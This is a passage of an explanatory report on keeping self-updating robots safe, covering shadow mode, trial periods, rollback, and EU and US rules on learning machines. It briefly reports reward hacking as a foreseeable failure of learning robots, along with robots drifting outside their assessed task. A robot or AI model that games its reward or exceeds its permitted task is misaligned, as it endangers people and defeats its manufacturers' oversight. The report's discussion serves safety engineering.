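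The developer should also track control timing by version. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which new camera software leaves a mobile robot's success rate at 96%. But the slowest 1% of its control cycles now take at least 128 milliseconds, up from 72, and the deadline is 100. The paper recommends restricting the robot's movement, halting the release and restoring the last validated set of software, model and calibration, without waiting for a collision.

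### Running the new version without control of the robot

In shadow mode, the new policy receives live sensor data and logs what it would do, while the current policy moves the robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after tests on stored scenarios and in simulation, and before a release to a small part of the system. Unlike those earlier tests, shadow mode compares the policies' actions under the day's actual lighting, mugs and timing. The shadow policy should run on its own computer, because sharing one could slow the policy that controls the robot.

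In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow running as part of a complete upgrade procedure for a simulated robot arm. They built harmless and deliberately faulty new versions of its grasping, aligning and placing skills. Some faulty versions required wider permissions, and others could no longer abort safely. The procedure included static and simulated checks before the shadow run, and monitoring and rollback after activation.

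Over six rounds and 15 repetitions, the procedure never activated an unsafe version. When the researchers installed every new version immediately, 60% of activations in the last round were unsafe. About 40% of the faults found in trials before activation appeared only in shadow mode, including every case in which a skill kept retrying erratically.

There were no unsafe activations in the 15 final rounds, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%, and the researchers had designed the faults themselves. It is also hard to judge how much the procedure holds back performance. The final success rate was 67.4% with the procedure, 72.9% with immediate installation and 65.5% with no upgrades. The 2-point gain over never upgrading is smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the procedure blocks bad versions than that it lets useful improvements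 through.

A shadow policy proposes actions without controlling the robot, so testers can't observe the results of those actions. If it proposes a new grip, they can't tell from the log whether the mug would have stayed in the gripper. At some point the new version has to take control, at first with few robots, low speed and no people nearby.

### Trial periods on working robots

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, have built a system that tests each version during real tasks. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model decides when to call a vision-language-action model and when to use scripted movements. After retraining, the new policy gets a trial period in which the old one stands by as a fallback. Robo-COP adopts the new policy only if the skills it was trained for have improved and two further conditions hold:

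*task success in the trial period ≥ old policy's recent success − margin*

*completion rate for each earlier skill ≥ old policy's rate − margin*

On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP rejected 5 of 12 candidates. It reached 73.8% success on new test scenes, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy and 65.8% for a version that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every result. On real hardware, Robo-COP adopted one candidate, which raised success on its task from 35% to 70% in 20 trials. It rejected a candidate for another task and chose not to retrain for a third.

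This is the best available evidence that checking each version improves performance. It isn't a safety test, because the conditions cover task completion, not harm. The real trial periods lasted ten attempts, and ten attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Robo-COP also checks an earlier skill only if the candidate has used it often enough, which would exempt a rare response such as backing away. Because each adopted policy becomes the next standard of comparison, Robo-COP is vulnerable to the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

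### A version to return to

All of these measures rely on the developer's ability to undo an update. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a record-keeping system in which a software agent compares each candidate policy with its parent and recommends whether to release the candidate, hold it, roll back or collect more data. The record includes the version to return to, and a human operator confirms the decision.

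Rollback can fail. When Qin and colleagues disturbed their simulated arm after an upgrade with sensor noise, delays or shifted objects, about 80% of rollbacks restored safe operation. The failures are a reason to rehearse rollback before relying on it. Gao and colleagues propose that a robot check its calibration and pass a physical test after rollback before it returns to work. They also point out that rollback cannot recover a spilled laboratory sample.

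Robo-COP shows that restoring the old weights may not be enough to undo an update. During a trial period, the language model records the candidate's failures in its memory as advice against using the learned policy. After the old policy is restored, that advice refers to a policy that no longer runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the system mark such notes as unverified after every adoption or rejection. A mug-packing robot that returned to an old policy but kept the new one's memory would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

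### What nobody has built yet

Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces the rule against losing protected abilities, and they find that current safeguards largely ignore changes to the body. Nobody can yet prove that a physical robot's self-made updates will only improve it, so repeated measurement has to replace proof. There is also no agreed way to audit an update afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proofs cover certain structured changes to models and controllers, but not arbitrary changes in how a robot learns. They also note that there is little evidence of any kind on whether a robot stays safe through a series of such changes, and that no guarantee covers abrupt events outside the assumed limits.

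Both groups also report that no benchmark tests what they propose. Nguyen and colleagues consider building one mostly an engineering task, because realistic simulators, automatic scoring and shared robot test platforms already exist separately. A developer could start small at a fenced test station by deliberately changing the glaze, the lighting and then the gripper, and letting the robot update itself after each change. The developer would record the four measures alongside the results of the fixed safety tasks.

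## What the law requires of machines that go on learning

A developer who tests a robot's safety after every update mostly does so by choice, because few laws mention machines that keep learning. The main exception is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the European Union. According to its preamble, newer machines can learn to perform new actions, and a Commission report found gaps in the older rules.

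The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The June 2023 text set the date as 14 January, but a correction published five days later changed it, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by IBF Solutions, which sells safety software to machine builders.

The Regulation exempts machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, which probably covers many of the experiments in earlier sections. A company that builds a learning robot for its own warehouse must still comply, because the Regulation treats it as the manufacturer.

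### Which learning systems need an outside assessment

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines before they attach the CE marking. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must take part in the assessment. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine, if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function.

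A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase the risk the measure was meant to reduce. For example, stopping the arm when a hand enters the carton is a safety function, but finding a quicker grip on a mug is not.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm that when a learning safety system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system. Manufacturers of some other risky machines can avoid an outside assessment by fully applying a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised). The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) make clear that this option doesn't exist for learning safety systems.

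The manufacturer can choose between several forms of assessment. In a type examination, the notified body examines a design and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's procedures for design and testing. Full quality assurance seems better suited to a component that keeps learning, because the audit can cover how the manufacturer trains, tests and accepts updates.

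### Duties on the control system

The Regulation's technical requirements apply more widely than the notified body's assessment. They cover any control system with self-evolving behaviour that is designed to work with some autonomy, whether or not the learned part protects people.

The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Fixed software can enforce the movement limit by checking the arm's position, as ENPIRE's stations do, but the task limit is harder to enforce. If the mug-packing robot learns to push a neighbouring carton aside to make room, the arm may stay inside its permitted space while doing something the manufacturer never assessed.

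The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A separate log must record interventions and the versions of safety software loaded after sale, for five years after each upload. If a hand detector were retrained every night, that log would eventually hold about 1,825 versions. Both records exist only to prove conformity when an authority asks. Neither rule requires anyone to compare the versions and look for a decline.

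The grasping policy isn't safety software in this example, so neither rule clearly applies to its nightly versions. A more general rule requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software. This evidence would show that an update took place, but not whether the robot became more dangerous.

It must always be possible to correct the machine so that it remains inherently safe. For a learning robot, this seems to require at least a way to stop further updates and a tested version to return to.

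The Regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while it learns, if they could lead to hazardous situations. No acceptance test can verify that this requirement is fully met. For example, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. Some of the Regulation's objectives may be unattainable with the state of the art, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. Speed and force limits that the learning process can't alter are a more convincing way to comply than only testing each new policy.

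The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that arise from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Reward hacking is an unintended evolution, so a narrow reading of this requirement could exclude it. The narrow reading would be a poor basis for a risk assessment, because experiments such as the one with the drawers have made reward hacking foreseeable, and the ban on hazardous changes applies whatever the manufacturer intended.

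### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after sale, while a broad reading also covers networks that learned during development and then stopped. The choice matters a great deal because most machine-learning models in use no longer learn, so the narrow reading would exclude them.

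Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, defends the broad reading. It argues that a trained network is hard to predict because of how it acquired its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning. A frozen network that detects people would therefore need an outside assessment. Intertek sells compliance services for the Regulation and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the preamble gives its argument some support. Its reasons for involving a third party include dependence on data and opacity, and both apply to frozen networks. KAN (2021), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, had already pointed out that models which don't learn in operation can also be hard to assess and verify.

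The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request* (2024) also suggests that "self-evolving" includes frozen models, which no longer learn. It describes high-risk AI in machinery as safety systems with self-evolving behaviour, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes frozen models among its high-risk systems. However, the document was a staff draft that expressly did not state the Commission's official position.

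The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen model doesn't evolve, and its developers, not the model, changed its weights. Intertek itself says many technologists would assume this reading. The technical requirements also refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to behaviour that evolves during its life. The AI Act, by contrast, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (SpringLex, 2024). Because of the word "may", that definition covers systems that never adapt, and the Machinery Regulation has no similar wording.

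One sentence in the preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". This clearly excludes a conventional emergency-stop program. A frozen network meets the first condition if "learning" means learning after sale, but whether it meets the second is debatable, because its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer.

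Four European industry associations took neither side. They said the meaning was still unsettled and asked for at least 24 more months before the rules on learning safety systems applied, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that these machines are considered high-risk for good reason. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without saying why.

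Official guidance has not resolved the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of a guide, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October the editorial group had not fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The guide won't be binding in any case, so only the EU's Court of Justice could give a final answer.

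The narrow reading has stronger support in the text. It also gives manufacturers a reason to freeze a safety system, which makes the system easier to test. But it lets a manufacturer assess an opaque hand detector itself. Until a court decides, a manufacturer that uses a trained model to protect people would be wise to plan for an outside assessment, because it may otherwise sell machines without a certificate they need.

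### A robot that retrains its grip every night

Suppose the mug-packing robot retrains its grasping policy every night, while a separate system with fixed, conventional logic handles emergency stops. Neither needs a notified body on either reading, because the grasping policy has no safety function, and the emergency stop, which does have one, was never trained and doesn't evolve.

The result changes if a learned component protects people:

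| Design | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learning grasping policy, conventional emergency stop | No outside assessment | No outside assessment |
| The same, plus a frozen neural network that detects hands and stops the arm | No outside assessment | Hand detector |
| The same, but the hand detector also retrains | Hand detector | Hand detector |
| Learning grasping policy that the manufacturer relies on to back away from hands | Grasping policy | Grasping policy |

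The last row gives manufacturers a reason not to rely on learned behaviour to protect people, which is good engineering as well.

As the first row shows, the law never requires an outside assessor to examine the part of the robot that changes every night, however that part is trained. This is a weakness because the manufacturer, who must assess that part, also chose the reward, the grader and the acceptance test.

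An update to the grasping policy can also undermine a system that a notified body has approved. If the assessment of a hand detector assumed a certain arm speed and the policy then learned to move the arm faster, the detector's warnings would come too late. The manufacturer should therefore set a fixed maximum speed in software separate from the policy and state that limit in the evidence for the detector.

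### When an update requires a new assessment

The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that comes after the machine's sale or first use and that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must make further protection necessary. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

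Few nightly updates would meet all these conditions, because the manufacturer planned the retraining and even a dangerous new grip might not require a new guard. The same is true of corrections a factory worker makes on the spot, if the manufacturer designed the robot to be corrected that way. The manufacturer then remains responsible for having assessed what such corrections can do.

It is unclear whether a plan to retrain covers everything the retraining might produce. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises this question about the AI Act, which has a similar definition. A learning system's behaviour may drift within known bounds but in an unpredictable direction, and the Commission hasn't addressed whether such drift counts as foreseen. A sensible interpretation would accept only changes whose limits and tests the manufacturer wrote down in advance. Otherwise a manufacturer could exempt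 any change by stating in the documentation that the robot will learn.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A change outside that description may require a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

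Another provision, in Article 15, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs of later operations. A robot that trains on its own scored attempts contains such a loop, because its grader's errors shape the attempts it trains on next. The provision doesn't prescribe a test for these loops.

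### What the 2026 amendments changed

Neither of these AI Act provisions now applies directly to machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products subject to only a few articles of the AI Act, in order to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The feedback-loop provision is part of the accuracy and robustness rules, so some version of it should carry over. The exception for changes determined in advance is not among the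 rules the Commission must reflect. Unless the Commission adds something similar, only the Machinery Regulation's vaguer test of whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change will apply to machinery.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, says the amendments are meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but cautions that the effect will depend on the Commission's text. For about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, learning machines may be sold under the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements alone. While the amendments were being negotiated, the German machine builders' association VDMA complained that complicated new provisions were burdening a change meant to reduce bureaucracy.

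The new requirements may not apply to the nightly grasping policy either, because they will cover only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The Act's amended definition of a safety component includes a part whose malfunction endangers people, which could describe a policy that moves a heavy arm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat this definition as independent of those in other laws. But a safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to must also undergo a third-party assessment, and a robot with a conventional emergency stop normally doesn't need one.

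### Approving changes in advance: the American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure, though only for medical devices. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each. A change that departs from the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

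In guidance for devices with AI that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for three documents. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If a modified version fails its test, the manufacturer should not release it.

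The procedure allows automatic updates in principle. The guidance covers both changes that software makes by itself and changes that need a human decision, and the plan must state which kind each change is. Updates may also differ between devices, for example to suit one hospital's patients. But the FDA has to accept the testing method before any of these updates are made, so a device can't simply learn from whatever it encounters.

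The law also prevents small losses in later versions of a device from lowering the standard for the next device. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has changed under the plan, the manufacturer must use the version that the FDA authorised before those changes for the comparison.

Europe's medical regulators have moved in a similar direction. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that two EU advisory bodies recommend that the AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance also cover medical devices. It adds that notified bodies tend to be strict in practice, partly because of liability risks.

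A plan of this kind for the mug-packing robot might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | New weights for the grasping policy, with the same arm, gripper and range of mugs. The speed and force limits, hand detector, grader and acceptance test stay fixed |
| Test of each change | Fresh packing trials scored by an independent evaluator, staged tests with a dummy hand, and a check of the alarm threshold, followed by a slow trial period with the previous version ready to return |
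| Expected effects | Fewer dropped mugs, but possibly harder grips or new paths near people, with every version compared against both the original and an absolute limit on harm |

The plan should also name the events that suspend it, such as a new gripper or a supplier's new glaze, because the approved tests may no longer be suitable.

The number of trials would limit how often the robot could update. Under the first section's requirement, each daily update would need 886 clean trials. These would take 25 hours at the pace of the automated drawer station, so testing could not keep up with daily updates. With weekly updates, each policy would need 692 clean trials, which would take about 20 hours. The plan could therefore allow training every night but release only one candidate a week.

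A robot is harder to cover with such a plan than most diagnostic software. A manufacturer can test a new version of an image classifier on stored scans, because the classifier's answer doesn't alter the next scan. A robot's movement changes what its cameras see next, so part of the test must run on hardware or in a validated simulator. Still, the three documents would fill much of the gap in the Machinery Regulation, because an outside reviewer would examine the learning process before the robot began to change. No US agency runs a comparable approval procedure for warehouse robots.

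### What robot safety standards cover

Standards turn general legal duties into measurable requirements. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. It contains detailed requirements for functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, and for work close to people. These can limit what a learned policy does, but the standard has no procedure for approving a policy that retrains itself after installation, so Nguyen and colleagues' criticism that safety standards assume fixed, certified behaviour still applies.

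The standard for service robots, ISO 13482, emphasises using reliable sensors, managing uncertainty and verifying decisions with several kinds of sensor, according to *Embodied AI* (2025). These checks help if one camera is wrong, but they don't establish whether a robot's latest training has made it grip harder.

More general documents address the problem more directly. According to IBF Solutions, the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing a machine's risks, includes content from ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery. The draft addresses AI behaviour that develops in unintended ways, which the Machinery Regulation's wording on "intended evolution" doesn't clearly cover. A second technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 from 2024, covers AI and functional safety. Technical reports give information and advice, so a manufacturer can't claim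 conformity with them as it can with a standard.

In a 2024 draft request, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for robotics standards that cover safety functions that learn, with a first deadline of 20 January 2026. In more general entries, it also asked for standards on machines whose ordinary behaviour evolves. According to EUROGIP, no harmonised standard for AI under the Machinery Regulation was available by August 2026. The July amendments allow manufacturers to use recognised AI Act standards in the meantime, but those are also late. A manufacturer that sells a learning robot in January 2027 will therefore have to devise its own tests and justify them in its technical file.
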